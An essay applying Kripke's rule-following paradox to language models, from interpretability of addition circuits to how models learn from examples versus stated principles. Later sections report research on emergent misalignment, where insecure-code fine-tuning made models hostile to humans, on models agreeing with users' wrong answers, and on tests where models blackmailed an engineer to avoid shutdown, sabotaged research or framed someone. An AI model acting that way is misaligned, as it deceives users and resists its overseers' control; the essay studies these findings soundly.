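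So far, this shows only underdetermination. Chomsky can say that her brain is in one state or the other, and that more research might find out which. His account has more difficulty with correctness. He holds that the rules of a person's language imply nothing about what she ought to do, and that asking which of two communities' rules is correct makes no more sense than asking whether English or French is correct. McNally and McNally object that if, whatever a speaker says, some private rule could justify it, the difference between correct and incorrect disappears. That follows only if nothing about her determines which private rule she has, so their objection works only if the sceptic's argument has already succeeded.

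Researchers can sometimes separate competence from performance inside a network. In many of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers about months, one part of the model had added correctly and a later part had failed to use the result. This is much better evidence of competence than most linguists have. But the researchers had to decide which numbers the first part's values stood for before they could describe it as adding.

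### A law behind the use

Paul Horwich offers a different way to separate the rule from the deviations. *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) explains his theory and applies it to language models. For Horwich, a word's meaning comes from the basic fact that explains its overall use. This fact takes the form of an idealised law under which speakers regularly accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. For example, people tend to accept "that is red" when they are looking at something red. Like the ideal gas law, the law describes what would happen without disturbing factors, so occasional mistakes do not refute it.

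Horwich answers the third objection to dispositionalism in much the same way as the critics who deny that meaning is normative. He argues that the law is a plain fact about what people do, and that a speaker's reasons to follow it come from her wish to communicate.

Janović and Babič think it reasonable to say that training builds such laws into a language model, since the model uses most words much as the community does. The learning algorithm would then play the role that other speakers play for a child. But they hesitate to conclude that the model follows rules, even implicitly. Horwich later suggested that following a rule also involves correcting oneself, though he doubted that this was strictly necessary. Janović and Babič think a model revises its answers only when someone prompts it. This is no longer true of models that write long reasoning before they answer, since they often go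 back and change a step unprompted. Janović and Babič also argue that a language model has no sensors, but many current models take images as well as text.

Finding the law is a more serious difficulty. If a model's use of "+" comes from a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues claim, no single law explains it, and Horwich's theory may imply that "+" has no definite meaning for the model. If the use comes from one method, as in the network that adds by rotation, it is clearer what "+" means on his theory. The theory therefore makes interpretability research relevant to meaning in a way that simple dispositionalism does not. The sceptic will ask why the law is "give the sum, apart from disturbances" and not "give the quum, apart from disturbances". Horwich can answer that the first law explains the speaker's use better, but only where the two laws would lead to different use. For numbers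 that nobody can handle, there is no use to explain, so he has to rely on the first law being simpler.

### The machine that fell from the sky

If human dispositions are too unreliable to fix what a speaker means, she might say that she means the function her calculator computes. Kripke discusses this proposal in his 1982 book and again in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) summarises the lecture from a transcript. In it, Kripke spoke for himself rather than on Wittgenstein's behalf, and argued against functionalism, the view that a mental state, like a state of a computer program, is defined by what it does rather than by what it is made of.

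The speaker may use "the machine" to mean its program. But a program is a set of instructions that someone has to interpret. If the sceptic can reinterpret "plus", he can also reinterpret the instructions for computing it.

She may instead mean the physical object, which is finite. In the lecture Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length but cannot multiply them. Addition goes column by column and requires storing only the carry, while multiplication requires storing more as the numbers get longer. So no physical machine can multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess imagines "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. Nothing a real machine ever does will show whether it computes multiplication or nultiplication.

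Physical machines also break down. Kripke argues that we cannot solve this problem by saying that a machine computes whatever it would output if it never malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not determine what anything is supposed to do. The same event can be a malfunction in a machine running one program and normal operation in a machine running another. Burgess considers this reply the most important point in the lecture.

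Suppose an adding circuit has room for only eight binary digits. Given 200 and 100, it outputs 44, because the true sum is 300 and the circuit has no place to record 256. That output is wrong if the circuit is meant to do ordinary addition, but correct if it is meant to do addition modulo 256. An engineer can look up the specification to find out which was intended. As Burgess notes, we overlook how much depends on the specification because the computers we talk about have designers, whose intentions determine what counts as a breakdown.

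In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) takes Kripke's complaint to be that computational theories have no non-circular way to say that a physical system computes any particular function with infinitely many inputs. He argues that the standard account of computing can answer this objection. Roughly, on that account, a system computes a function if its physical states correspond to the steps of a program and the laws of nature take it from each step to the next under suitable conditions. This looks promising because one can state the conditions in physical terms, such as a range of voltages and temperatures, without mentioning addition.

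Jeff Buechner defends Kripke by arguing that a claim about what a machine would have output without a malfunction already assumes which program it is running, as Feser (2012) reports in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Asking the programmer concedes that the machine alone does not settle the matter. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the argument to all physical computers. At every step, an observer can count what happened as normal operation or as a breakdown. With one kind of breakdown, the number of possible descriptions doubles at each step, so twenty steps allow more than a million. With two kinds, it triples. Buechner also rejects a weaker reading of this scepticism, on which some source of evidence might still settle what the machine computes.

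Physical conditions of the kind a defender of the standard account needs do exclude many of these descriptions. If a chip behaves regularly between two temperatures and erratically outside them, calling the first range normal is not arbitrary. But such conditions don't help with the adding circuit, which outputs 44 even when its physical conditions are normal. If one also requires that the circuit have enough room for the answer, it computes ordinary addition. But a larger circuit could be built for either ordinary addition or addition modulo 256, and nothing in the small circuit shows which of the two is its proper extension.

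### When nobody wrote the program

Kripke's argument leaves calculators with a definite function because somebody designed them. It poses a much greater problem for brains, which no human designed. Burgess adds that even if a god designed them, we would need that god to reveal which program he had in mind. Otherwise, we can regard a brain as running many different programs. Feser thinks a divine programmer would not help, since the meaning of our thoughts would then be in God's mind and not in ours, just as the meaning of a written sentence is not in the ink.

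A trained network falls between a calculator and a brain, because engineers write its general design and training program but not the steps by which it adds. An engineer who trains a small network on sums still intends it to add, and her intention determines what counts as a mistake as firmly as a calculator designer's does. The developers of a general-purpose language model have much vaguer intentions, such as that its answers be accurate and useful. They would call 5 a mistake if someone showed it to them, but perhaps none of them was thinking about addition when training started. Users have intentions too, and Buechner asks which user decides what a computer computes and how competent that user must be.

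In pretraining, the training objective, the formula for the error that training reduces, is the wrong standard to substitute for the designer. It does separate better outputs from worse ones, and the program applies it billions of times without a person judging each output, but the error is lowest when the model reproduces people's mistakes as often as people make them. Suppose that in the training text "19 + 19 =" precedes 38 in 97 cases out of 100 and 28 in the other three. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 has an average error of about 0.13. A model that is surer of the right answer, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, has an average error of about 0.21. If the objective determined what the model was supposed to do, the model would be a predictor of text, and a wrong sum could be what it ought to output.

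In post-training, an automatic check may compare the model's answers with those of a calculating program. This training objective favours correct sums. But the program is another finite machine, and it counts as a check on addition because engineers chose it for that purpose, so the objective depends on their intentions and does not replace them. It also applies only to the answers it scores. If 68 + 57 never comes up in training, the answer 125 is never scored above the answer 5. We can say how those answers would have been scored only by assuming that the checking program adds.

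### Functions from a history of selection

Ruth Millikan explains function without a designer. She holds that a thing's function is the effect that explains why earlier things of its kind survived and were copied. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals with hearts had descendants. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Her theory allows for error because a thing can have a function that it has no disposition to perform. On this point she differs from the dispositionalists, although *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* lists her among them.

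Millikan responded to Kripke's problem with the example of the male hoverfly, which catches passing females by turning through an angle that depends on how fast their image moves across his eye. He knows no geometry, but his ancestors caught mates because they turned according to this rule. His nervous system therefore has the function of conforming to it, and a fly that turns the wrong way has made a mistake. An odd rule might differ from this one only for some angle that no ancestor ever met. Millikan replies that the exception does nothing to explain the ancestors' success, so selection did not favour the odd rule.

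Burgess, by contrast, thinks that after Darwin we can say what the heart does but not what it is for. Buechner objects that for any program natural selection may have given us, there is another with equal survival value. Millikan can accept this and still hold that only one of the two programs explains our survival. Her answer is attractive, but it relies on the assumption that an explanation is better if its rule has no exceptions that explain nothing, which is close to the appeal to simplicity that Kripke rejected.

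Training resembles natural selection in some ways. A change to the weights usually lasts because it reduced the error, much as a trait lasts because it helped animals survive. Networks don't normally reproduce, but developers do compare several versions of a model, copy the one that performs best and discard the others. So it makes some sense to say that a part of a network has the function of adding if it persisted because it added.

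Nanda and colleagues' network is a difficult case. Its memorised answers and its rotation method both got the training sums right, but the penalty on large weights removed only the memorised answers. The rotation method therefore survived because it produced the right answers with smaller weights. It also worked on sums outside the training set, but that had no influence on its survival.

If a network is trained only on sums of numbers below 57, its parts survive because they gave the right answers to those sums. We can describe what they did as adding, and Millikan has a good reason to prefer that description to computing quus. But we can also describe it as giving the sums of numbers below 57, which involves no odd exception and does not extend to larger numbers. If that is the function, an output of 5 for 68 + 57 is neither correct nor a mistake. Millikan needs a reason to prefer the wider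 description, and the training history does not provide one.

The theory also has a strange consequence for copies. If someone chose weights at random and happened to get exactly those of a trained model, the two networks would always give the same outputs for the same inputs, but only the trained one would have functions and could make mistakes. Millikan accepts the same consequence for an animal that came into existence by chance.

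### Does an addition circuit settle it?

The thesis that lists Millikan among the dispositionalists treats a rule-following disposition as a real state responsible for behaviour, not just a summary of what someone would do. Researchers can look for that state in a neural network. If they find a circuit that adds, they seem to have found the fact that the sceptic said did not exist.

Researchers can rule out some of the sceptic's suggestions by examining a network's circuit. If they know how the network turns 68 and 57 into an output, and no part of the mechanism responds specially to numbers of 57 or more, they can be confident that it will not suddenly start to output 5. This is much stronger evidence than they would get from testing it on more sums.

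Calling it an addition circuit is nevertheless an interpretation. The 12-hour clock takes 8 and 6 to 2, which is addition if the marks on its face stand for their usual numbers. Suppose instead that each mark n stands for the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by 13. Then 8 stands for 9, 6 stands for 12 and 2 stands for 4. Since 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13, the clock has multiplied. The same holds for every pair of marks, so a circuit that works this way can be read as adding or as multiplying. The usual reading is the sensible one because the network's inputs and outputs are numerals that people use for numbers, but inspecting the circuit alone would not reveal how people use them.

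Even under the usual reading, a circuit may fit more than one function. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B form groups whose longest period is 100. Every shorter period divides 100, so the groups respond to 22 and 122 in the same way. By themselves, they fit addition and addition modulo 100 equally well, and another part of the model has to supply the hundreds. Examining the rest of the model would decide between these two functions. But the whole model is also finite, so the sceptic can always choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the model to process.

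A realist about meaning, who thinks that there are facts about what people mean, can reply that this standard is too strict. A brain is also finite, makes mistakes and eventually stops working. If neuroscientists found the mechanism by which a woman adds, the sceptic could redescribe it in the same ways, for example as computing a function that differs from addition for numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime. If such redescriptions show that a network does not mean addition, they show that she does not either. Since she plainly does, the realist concludes that a mechanism doesn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. It is enough that addition explains the mechanism's workings and mistakes better than the alternatives do, and a network could also meet that standard.

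This reply works against anyone who thinks that human meaning depends entirely on the brain, but some philosophers disagree. Feser holds that grasping abstract concepts is not a material process, and takes Kripke's argument to show that no program running in a brain could explain it. Boghossian has argued from the finiteness of our dispositions that if there are definite facts about meaning, facts of other kinds cannot determine them, and Hattiangadi has argued that the physical facts do not determine what our thoughts are about. For them, the sceptic is right about both networks and brains, but people still mean addition because what they mean depends on more than the workings of their brains. They still have to explain how we know that a network lacks whatever else meaning depends on, since on their view its physical workings would not determine that either.

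## Do AI systems learn concepts from examples or from stated rules?

A teacher can teach addition by showing examples and correcting the learner's attempts, or by stating the rule in words. Similarly, developers train language models on examples of good replies, and some also train them on written principles and on explanations of why one reply is better than another.

### When the rule needs explaining too

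Suppose the teacher tells Wittgenstein's pupil to write the next number but one each time. If he can't apply these words until he has interpreted them, he may decide that past 1000 "next but one" means what other people call "next but three", and write 1004. She can explain what "next but one" means, but he has to interpret that explanation too, and every further explanation she adds.

In §201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argues that if every rule needs an interpretation, no rule can determine what anyone should do, because the rule can be interpreted so that any given action agrees with it or conflicts with it. Talk of agreement or conflict would then mean nothing. He thinks this paradox comes from a misunderstanding, and that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp by what they do from case to case, when they follow the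 rule or go against it.

Glüer and Wikforss think the regress is why Wittgenstein gave up the idea that rules determine meaning. In their view, a rule can guide a speaker only through some expression of it, and any expression can be interpreted in several ways. Child replies that the regress refutes only the view that a rule determines nothing until someone interprets it. On Child's reading, the signpost in Wittgenstein's example determines which way to go without being interpreted.

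John McDowell bases a reply to Kripke on the same remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks Kripke accepted a paradox that Wittgenstein wanted to dissolve. For McDowell, the mistake is to assume that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before it can determine what accords with it. Someone who has grown up with signposts sees one and turns left without choosing between readings of it. The encyclopedia objects that the sceptic can still ask what makes turning left correct without that assumption, because the extensionality condition alone raises the question. The objection seems right, so McDowell's reading does not answer the constitutive question. It does explain how teaching can succeed, since explanations can stop once the learner has been trained to respond correctly.

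Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises and accepts that the conclusion follows from them, but does not draw the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding statements, and the tortoise accepts each one but still does not draw the conclusion. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, compares this with correcting a language model that has made a mistake in its written working. The model may keep producing correct statements of the rule without ever applying it.

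A trained network easily avoids the regress of interpretations. When it receives 68 and 57, its weights turn them into an output without any choice between readings of a rule. But a thermostat avoids the regress in the same way. McDowell also warns against the opposite mistake of thinking that if people don't interpret rules, they merely have habits, and nothing makes one response more correct than another. He thinks training in a custom gives people something between interpretation and mere habit. Showing that a network has this is much harder than showing that it works without interpretations.

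Wright doubts that rules guide even people in the simplest cases. On what he calls the modus ponens model, a person follows a rule by combining it with a judgement about her situation. If the rule is "when it rains, take an umbrella", she sees that it is raining and takes one. The rule for "red" would be to call a thing "red" when it is red. To apply that rule, she must first judge that the thing is red, which requires the concept the rule was supposed to teach her. Wright concludes that in such cases we are not really guided by anything. Boghossian adds that moving from a rule to what it requires is an inference, and that making inferences is itself a way of following rules.

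Wright's argument shows a limit on what stated rules can do, even if we don't accept his conclusion. The rule "Refuse requests that would help someone hurt others" is useful only to a learner who can already recognise such requests, and a further rule for recognising them would require other concepts. So some concepts must come from another kind of training.

### Trainers who know the rules

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars started from a similar regress in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, and obeying a rule required understanding it, a child would already need a language to learn her first rule. Sellars avoided the regress with a third possibility, between obeying a rule and happening to conform to it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. Someone can make a move "because of the system" to which it belongs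 without having the system in mind. For example, the turns and wiggles of a bee's dance happen because they belong to a pattern that helps the hive find food, but no bee has to know the pattern.

In later papers he applied the idea to children. Clockmakers follow the rule that clocks ought to strike on the hour, though the clocks themselves don't follow it. Similarly, parents know that a child ought to say "red" when she sees something red and is asked its colour, so they encourage and correct her until she does. At first only the parents follow a rule. It affects what the child says through their knowledge of it, not her own. Once she can talk about how people use words, she can follow the rule herself and correct others.

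Post-training closely resembles a parent teaching a child to use words, because the people who supply the demonstrations and ratings know what a good answer looks like, and the model comes to behave as their standards require. Pretraining resembles it less. The people who wrote the training text knew how to use their words, which gave the text its regularities, so their grasp of the rules helps to explain what the model does. But they were not training anything, and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce their mistakes, which a parent would correct.

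Sellars also distinguished three kinds of step in a language, and *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* recommends using this distinction to examine language models. Some steps go from words to words, as in an inference. Some go from the world into language, as when someone sees a red thing and says it is red. Others go from language into the world, as when someone says "I'll shut the door" and shuts it. A model that only reads and writes text takes only steps from words to words. Many current models also take in images and operate software, so they take some steps of the other two kinds.

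Parts of a model's training therefore fit Sellars's category, which describes the model better than either "it obeys rules" or "it happens to conform to them". But the category doesn't settle the inductive question, because a trainer who knows the rule may still accidentally teach a different pattern.

### Past tenses and invented adjectives

Psychologists and linguists argued in the 1980s about whether a neural network needs rules to learn a regular pattern. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. They didn't give it the rule "add -ed", but it got many unfamiliar regular verbs right, and at one stage it made mistakes like the ones children make when they say "comed". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a mechanism can behave in a regular way without containing an explicit statement of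 the rule that describes its behavior.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network was a poor model of a child. Its childlike stage came from an abrupt change in the verbs it was trained on, and it produced some bizarre forms, such as "membled" for "mailed". It also received only sounds, so it could not give "break" and "brake" different past tenses. Pinker later defended a theory that people form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory, where similar verbs influence one another.

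Regular verbs are a poor test of whether a model uses rules or analogies, because a rule and an analogy with familiar verbs both lead from "mail" to "mailed". *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a less regular part of English, the nouns formed by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" mostly take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either, as in "sensitivity" and "hyperactiveness".

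The team studied GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in that text. They then compared GPT-J's preferred nouns with those of two much simpler programs fitted to the same text. One program extracts rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores all the examples, compares a new adjective with each of them, and picks the noun ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to it. Each program had two versions, one that counts each different word once and one that counts every occurrence.

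The table gives the percentage of GPT-J's choices that each version matched.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The programs give different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". Among similar adjectives in "-lative", 88 have a noun in "-ity" and 27 have one in "-ness", so counting each word once favours "pepulativity". But one of the closest words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, while "manipulativity" occurs 26 times. The program that uses analogy and counts every occurrence picks "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

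For adjectives in "-ous", this is fairly good evidence for analogy. For those in "-ive", the better of the two rule programs was only 2.6 points behind, which was not a statistically significant difference. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten, so it is at most a rough description of what GPT-J does.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether GPT-J might use rules for the regular endings alone, as a theory with two mechanisms would suggest. If it forms "selfishness" by a rule for "-ish", how often the noun appears in the training text should not matter. They compared nouns that occur there at most ten times with nouns that occur more than a hundred times. GPT-J preferred the correct form more strongly for the common nouns, with every ending and prompt wording they tried. The effect was weaker for the more regular endings, as expected if similar words were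 competing. They conclude that GPT-J uses no rule for any of these endings.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The effect of frequency shows that GPT-J has stored a lot of information about individual words, but a system could do this and also have a rule for new words. The experiment is evidence against a clean division in which the system handles regular words without using memory.

The team also asked 22 native speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective. The program that came closest to their choices used analogy but counted each different word once, however often it occurred. GPT-J agreed with the majority on 63% of the adjectives in "-ive" and 50% of those in "-ous". GPT-4, a far more capable model, agreed on only 44% and 40%. People seem to ignore how often they have heard a particular word when they form a new one, while word frequency does affect the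 models' choices. Both models are old, and the team tested only a small part of English. Still, if teaching by example depends on shared reactions, it matters that the more capable model responded less like people than the weaker one did.

The network that adds by rotation, by contrast, works out new sums without comparing them with stored ones. Training on examples can therefore produce either a systematic method or something closer to a memory of similar cases, depending on how regular the subject is and on the network's inductive bias.

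### What insecure code teaches

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and it can change the model's behavior far beyond what the examples cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as answers expressing hostility to humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model designed for programming.

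In the control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, and neither did models fine-tuned on code that was just as insecure as the code in the main experiment but that the user had asked for as teaching material. The request helps explain the difference, since flawed code helps a student who needs it for a security lesson but harms a customer who doesn't know about the flaws.

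The original examples again underdetermine the rule. They fit "write insecure code when asked for code", but also "harm the user" and "behave like a bad person". These rules agree on every training example but lead to different responses when someone asks for advice about her marriage. None of them is strange, unlike the rule for quus. The engineers expected the models to learn the narrow rule about code, but the models partly learned a broad one.

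Models can learn a broad lesson even from harmless examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the models somewhat misaligned in general, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models respond as if there were ill will behind the examples. This is possible, but a liking for bad recorder playing does not readily suggest ill will. The examples may instead have taught the models to be unlike the usual helpful assistant, which would include having both strange tastes and malice.

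What a model learned before narrow fine-tuning affects how far the lesson spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal numerical values on the test questions before fine-tuning and used them to predict, in some detail, how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one, so the spread does not look like an accident of one training run.

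A 1939 lecture by Wittgenstein, which Child quotes, illustrates how the effect of an example depends on earlier training. Wittgenstein pointed to a coat and imagined telling his students that tailors now call its colour "Boo". They could all go and buy a coat of that colour, even though "boo" might have ten thousand meanings that fit the one example. The students would understand the word in the same way because they had the same earlier training, in which they learned what people usually do when they point at something and name a colour. Someone with different training might have taken "boo" to mean coats, or wool. Pretraining prepares a language model in a comparable way, and it evidently leads some models to generalise from examples of insecure code to malice.

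### The same examples with a different instruction

If the request around some code can change what a model learns from the code, engineers should be able to control what it learns by changing the request. Tan and colleagues tried this with a method they call inoculation prompting. They train the model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the trait they do not want it to learn, then test the model without the instruction.

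Their simplest experiment used mathematical questions with answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals too. They then used the same questions and answers but began every training example with an instruction. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model went back to English at test time but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals, the model wrote in Spanish with normal capitalization.

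Suppose that before fine-tuning the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.001. The error is about 6.9, the negative natural logarithm of 0.001. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to about 0.1, which leaves little to correct. The capitals remain as surprising as before, so training keeps changing the weights to produce them. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that an instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising.

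The instruction works only if it describes the trait. For the models trained on insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment, and so did a longer instruction about subtle errors in code. A similar instruction with no mention of errors did not help, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, so they had learned the narrow behavior without most of the broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues think that training on insecure code requested for a lesson doesn't cause broad misalignment for the same reason, since the user's request already accounts for the flaws.

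Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, set up a case even closer to Kripke's. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). In the training set, every review that mentioned the ambience scored 3 or 4, and every other review scored 2 or less. The scores therefore fitted two rules, "judge how positive the review is" and "score it high if it mentions the ambience". They reversed the connection in the test set, so a model that relied on mentions of ambience would do badly.

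Ordinary training led the model to rely partly on ambience. Wichers and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction that stated the wrong rule by telling the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention the ambience. This model did much better on the test, and with the best wording it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. Instructions about other topics, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

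Stated rules can thus affect what a model learns from examples, even when the model doesn't learn to obey them in general. The wrong rule accounted for one feature of the scores, and the model learned about the rest from the examples. Similarly, a child who hears her uncle swear while he reads a pirate's lines aloud learns less about how to talk to her grandmother than if he had sworn at dinner.

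The effect of an instruction also depends on earlier training. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in Spanish when the instruction was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. In this second round, "You are Bob" worked about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" at keeping Spanish out of the model's later answers, even though only the earlier examples had linked that sentence to Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and nobody knows why.

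The method is fragile. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to agree with users who gave wrong answers in mathematics. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but it became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond". In four tests, instructions that more strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training generally inoculated better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions produced cheating before training, so this measure could not predict which would inoculate, yet some did. Inoculation also doesn't erase the behaviour it suppresses. Tan and colleagues found that some instructions about writing code still brought out broad misalignment in models they had inoculated against it.

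### Training on written principles

Developers also state the rules they want a model to follow. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI objected that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the standard from the labels. They gave a model the text of OpenAI's safety policies and had it write out reasoning that referred to the policies before it answered. They then removed the policies from the prompts and trained a model on the questions, reasoning and answers. The trained model could recall the relevant policy and reason about it without the text in its prompt.

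Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules, though it still writes its principles down. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that an earlier constitution for its Claude models focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the one published in January 2026 leaves more to judgement in each situation. Anthropic grants that rules make a model more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for a user to argue away, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases. It prefers judgement elsewhere mainly because nobody can foresee every situation, and a rule can do harm when a model applies it rigidly where it does not serve its purpose.

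Another of Anthropic's reasons is that a rule can teach a model more than the behavior it prescribes. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a user brings up her feelings, even when this doesn't help her. Besides learning to make the recommendation, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that protects itself at the user's expense, and act accordingly in other conversations. Training on insecure code raises the same worry, but here the rule looks responsible.

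*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) directly compared demonstrations with explanations. Its tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could achieve its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of trials.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on demonstrations. They generated thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model chose the right action. Although these dilemmas were much like those in the tests, the training reduced the rate of wrong actions only to 15%.

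Next they generated answers to the same kind of dilemma with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The model still did the right thing in every example, but now it discussed the ethics of its choice more often. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. Because the instruction was absent in training, the model had to take on the trait itself. Inoculation prompting does the reverse, adding an instruction in training that was absent when the answers were produced, so that the model does not take on the trait.

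In the examples that did not resemble the tests, the user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the dilemmas. In the last step of making the conversations, Claude revised each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

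Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorts to blackmail in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. The demonstrations seem to have taught Sonnet 4.5 how to behave in the kind of dilemma they covered.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, then on a small amount of ordinary conversation. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned the constitution better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations with the same content. In related experiments on a smaller model, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

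### Did the reasons do the work?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Anthropic is more cautious in *Teaching Claude why*, its summary for general readers, where it reports an impression that principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two works best.

The caution is justified because the instruction that produced the better answers probably changed more than the reasons in them. A model told to think carefully may also write longer and clearer answers. The revision step that mattered so much was meant to bring answers closer to the constitution in general. A cleaner test would keep the actions and the length of the answers fixed and vary only the reasons, for instance by replacing good reasons with irrelevant ones. More varied training data also helped. The model behaved better in the tests when some training conversations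 included descriptions of software tools, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations and the descriptions explained nothing. The evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, most of them small or mid-sized.

Even so, something in the words that accompanied the choices in the examples affected which lesson the model learned. Two sets of examples showed the same choice in the same kind of dilemma, and one worked far better. Conversations in which the model only gave advice also changed what it did when it had to act. Copying is therefore a poor explanation of these results.

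A model trained on a stated principle does not necessarily consult it as a rule when working out what to do. During training, the model learns to predict the text of the principle, which changes its weights in the same way as any other text. At test time, it answers a dilemma without the constitution in its prompt. A model may write out a principle before it acts, but applying the principle still depends on its weights. Qwen3-32B failed at this step when it kept wrong records of an adding procedure it had been given. Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might recite the constitution and ignore it, like Carroll's tortoise. They found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, but a gap remained between what models said Claude believes and what they said when asked about their own beliefs.

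The stated principles also relied on much that the model had already learned. A document that recommends honesty over blackmail is useful to a model that has read millions of sentences about lies and threats, but it would be useless to a network trained only on sums. This is Wright's point about "red" on a larger scale, since a principle can guide a learner only through concepts the learner has already acquired in some other way.

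In §208 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein held that a teacher who explains a concept by examples and practice communicates no less than she knows. He was opposing the idea that examples only hint at a rule she has in mind but cannot express. Kutasov and colleagues' bare demonstrations seem to have communicated much less than their designers knew. But the practice Wittgenstein describes involves more than silent demonstrations. The teacher also reacts to the pupil's attempts, and people who share a practice explain and defend what they do.

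Practice plus stated reasons therefore explains these models' generalisation better than practice alone does, if "practice" means only examples of the right action. Wittgenstein's wider notion of practice already includes giving reasons, and the experiments suggest that a learner who sees only the actions is missing part of the practice. His account is thus a helpful guide to choosing training data, but nobody could have used it to predict that liking bad recorder music goes with malice, or that "behave" works where "respond" fails.

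## Does meaning require a community that corrects its members?

According to the sceptical solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, a teacher's reactions to a pupil's attempts not only help him learn but are also what entitle people to say that he means anything by his words. If so, a network's weights alone cannot settle whether it means addition by "plus", but its interactions with people might.

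### When may people say that someone means addition?

Having given up classical realism, Kripke's Wittgenstein no longer explains the sentence "Jones means addition by 'plus'" by its truth conditions, the facts that would make it true. He asks instead for the sentence's assertion conditions, the circumstances in which people may say it, and for the use they get from saying it. His answer runs as follows:

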